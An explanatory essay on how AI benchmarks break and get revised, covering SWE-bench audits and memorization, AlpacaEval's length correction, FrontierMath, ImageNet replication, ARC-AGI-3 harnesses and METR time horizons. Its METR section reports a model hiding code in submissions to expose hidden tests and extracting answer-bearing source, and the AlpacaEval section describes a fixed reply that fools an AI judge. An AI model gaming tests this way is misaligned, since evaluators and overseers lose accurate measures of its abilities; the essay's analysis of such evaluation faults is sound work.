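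The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a programmer who wrote correct code but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%. The best models were already close to that score. Because the audit covered only these problems, it was a good way to find tests that reject right answers, but tests that accept wrong answers are more likely to be among the 362 problems that OpenAI left out.

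The audit also found that models had memorized parts of the test. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The faulty problems had started to reward this memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about six points. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

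OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the test's public part as 731 tasks in four programming languages. Models seemed to have memorized much less of it, and none could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI audited this test too.

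OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks in a coding benchmark. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the whole benchmark). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

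These numbers make the top score look odd. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' higher count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, which could explain many of these passes. Guessing or memory could explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

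Verified probably measured coding ability better than the original, because engineers had removed many problems they considered unfair. Whether Pro improved on Verified is less clear. It reduced one kind of exploitation and covered more languages, but it has at least as many known faults. The rates of 16% and 30% aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI screened all of Pro but only part of Verified. As with Europe's emissions tests, replacing the metric narrowed one gap without preventing others. OpenAI has an interest in the result, since its own models are tested on these benchmarks and most of the faults it reported in Verified had lowered their scores.

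None of these audits compares the scores with an independent measure of coding ability. A Northwestern University study comes closer. It gave AI agents 112 real security bugs to repair, and applied a weak test and a stronger one to the same repairs. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that the newest Claude model tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but passed the tests the projects' maintainers had written for the fix only about 61% of the time. A repair can stop a crash by blocking one route to it while leaving the flaw in place. The stronger test also had faults. One agent wrote a correct fix along with a test that clashed with the maintainers' test file, and the benchmark counted the fix as a failure. Other agents looked up the official fix on the web or in the project's history, as a human programmer might.

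Later benchmarks were designed to avoid rigid tests. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives models instructions that read like ordinary messages, then has an AI agent write tests to suit each solution. Correct code should no longer fail because a function name differs from the one the tests expect, but the score now depends on an AI judge, which can also make mistakes. Test quality also matters in training. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* found that removing or repairing training tasks whose tests accepted wrong code improved accuracy on other problems.

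### Chat answers

AlpacaEval was revised to correct its AI judge's bias towards long answers. The benchmark gave models 805 instructions and used a version of GPT-4 to compare each answer with one from a reference model. Before the revision, a model's score was the share of comparisons it won, so developers could raise it by making the model's answers longer.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model that predicted the judge's choices from which AI model was answering, the instruction, and the difference in length between the two answers. They then calculated how often each AI model would have won if the answers had been equally long. Before this correction, the same AI model's score ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be brief or detailed, and afterwards it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's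 correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings, which are based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

This refinement succeeded by the standard its designers chose, although Chatbot Arena voters may also favor long answers too much. Chatbot Arena introduced its own adjustment for length and formatting later that year.

A few months later, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a program that gave the same reply to every instruction could win 86.5% of comparisons after the length correction. The best ordinary model they listed scored 57.5%. The reply, which answered none of the instructions, imitated the layout of the form that the judge had to fill in, so the judge misread which answer was which.

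Both results can be right. The correlation of 0.98 came from models built to answer the questions, none of which was trained to confuse the judge. A metric can therefore be useless for scoring a system built to exploit it, even if it is very accurate for the systems used to check it. The length correction could not help because it addressed a different fault.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because they depended on fooling a judge that is long out of date. Some researchers still report AlpacaEval scores, but developers now rely more on human votes and on professional tasks such as OpenAI's GDPval, where experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work. Human votes have weaknesses too. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama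 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the one with the highest score would look about two standard errors better than it was.

### Corrections that left the rankings alone

FrontierMath gives the best evidence for refinement among these benchmarks. It consists of difficult, original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. People then reviewed the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the new version, released on 12 June, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

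Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. This can happen because, when an answer key is wrong, every model that finds the right answer fails, and a model can hardly pass except by making the same mistake as the key. In the formula for scores, *g*, the pass rate on faulty problems, is therefore close to zero for every model, so removing the faults raises scores without changing the order much.

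The revision affected 19 of the 50 original problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier. If each fault caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% before the revision. OpenAI claims that its GPT-6 Astra model scores 98% on the corrected set, or 42 of 43 problems. This agreement also supports the new answer key, since wrong answers produced independently are unlikely to match so often. The model and the key may not be fully independent, however, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch also used AI to search for errors, so the review could have missed a mistake shared by the AI and the mathematicians.

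Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of correction because people can establish the right answer without knowing any model's answer, and they can fix one problem without affecting the others.

An older test of whether years of optimisation had ruined a benchmark used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For most of a decade, researchers had chosen between designs for image-recognition systems by their accuracy on the same photographs, so the chosen designs might simply have suited those photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by collecting 10,000 new photographs using the original procedure.

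The systems were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the old ones, but they ranked in mostly the same order. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one, so the newest systems lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. They should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting their systems to the old photographs, so most of the progress was real. In the American school district that changed its mathematics test, by contrast, the gains depended on which test teachers were preparing for.

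The new photographs were also harder than the researchers intended. Recht and colleagues had asked several people whether each photograph matched its label, and used the share who said yes to make the new set as difficult as the old one. With only a few judgements per photograph, some got a high share by luck. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this selection effect explains most of the fall in accuracy, leaving about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. The retest therefore contained a form of the regressional Goodhart effect.

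*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), another follow-up, was less reassuring. It collected more careful labels for the old photographs, many of which show several objects although the original label names only one. Earlier systems' gains carried over to the new labels, but the most recent gains were substantially smaller when measured with them. The original labels had been good enough to guide years of progress, and their errors started to matter only when systems became accurate enough to learn the labellers' habits.

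### Two scores for the same model

A benchmark can also change because people disagree about what it should measure. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple games without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. A harness, the software between the model and the game, determines which tools the model has and what it remembers.

The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record when the record got too long. In July 2026 OpenAI objected that this understated how well its models performed in normal use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

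The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. The foundation's results, published in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, cover six levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

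The widely reported 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores in each column. Effort level hardly affects the score with the adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning, but without it the score depends heavily on effort level and on how well the model selects what to write in its notes.

The two scores measure different things, so neither is simply an error. The people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking, which is a good argument for letting a model do the same. OpenAI's customers also use its models this way. ARC Prize argues that a truly general AI should manage with visible notes alone, and that a shared interface is the fairest way to compare companies. Metrologists would first ask what quantity is being measured, and "general intelligence" is too vague to settle which harness is right.

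Comparisons are misleading when the scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. A better harness can also help other companies' models. With one built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level.

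OpenAI proposed this revision and its models benefited from it, so it deserves more suspicion than a correction by an outsider. ARC Prize handled the problem sensibly by keeping the old harness, adding the new one and labelling both. This lets a developer argue for a change without erasing an unfavourable score. ARC Prize also says it is not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

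### When the estimate depends on cheating

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

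METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR counts an attempt with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Each method depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, though it may have cheated because that was easier, while counting it as a success assumes it could have. Leaving the attempt out assumes the remaining tasks are a fair sample, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so a few decisions about cheating can change the estimate substantially.

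More runs of the same kind would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which assumption is right. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it doesn't rest on METR's own metric. The choice of assumption also affects how the model ranks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

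Models differ widely in how much they cheat, so this error doesn't cancel out as FrontierMath's faulty answers did. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark that measures cheating, rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Testers could try to reduce cheating with clearer instructions, and METR thinks prompt wording affects how often it happens. But a lower rate would be hard to interpret. METR warns that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

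Some conclusions from METR's data would hold even if the data contained a large error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a writer on LessWrong, reanalysed the human completion times behind the horizon estimates. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the true horizons of three successive models are 1, 2 and 4 hours, multiplying them all by 2.3 still leaves each twice as long as the one before. An error that grows with task difficulty could still distort the trend, and this has not been tested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would look too short, and progress would look slower than it is.

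METR revised the test again in November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are probably closer to the research work that METR wants to measure, and they have no hidden answer for a model to extract. But the scores now depend on whether METR's staff can recognise good work.

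Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks records of real work would be a better measure of AI ability. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of task AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied. If he is right, METR's benchmark is becoming a less accurate measure of that ability. His evidence covers only a few months and comes from the companies' own figures, and work inside a company may differ from METR's tasks in ways that have little to do with ability.
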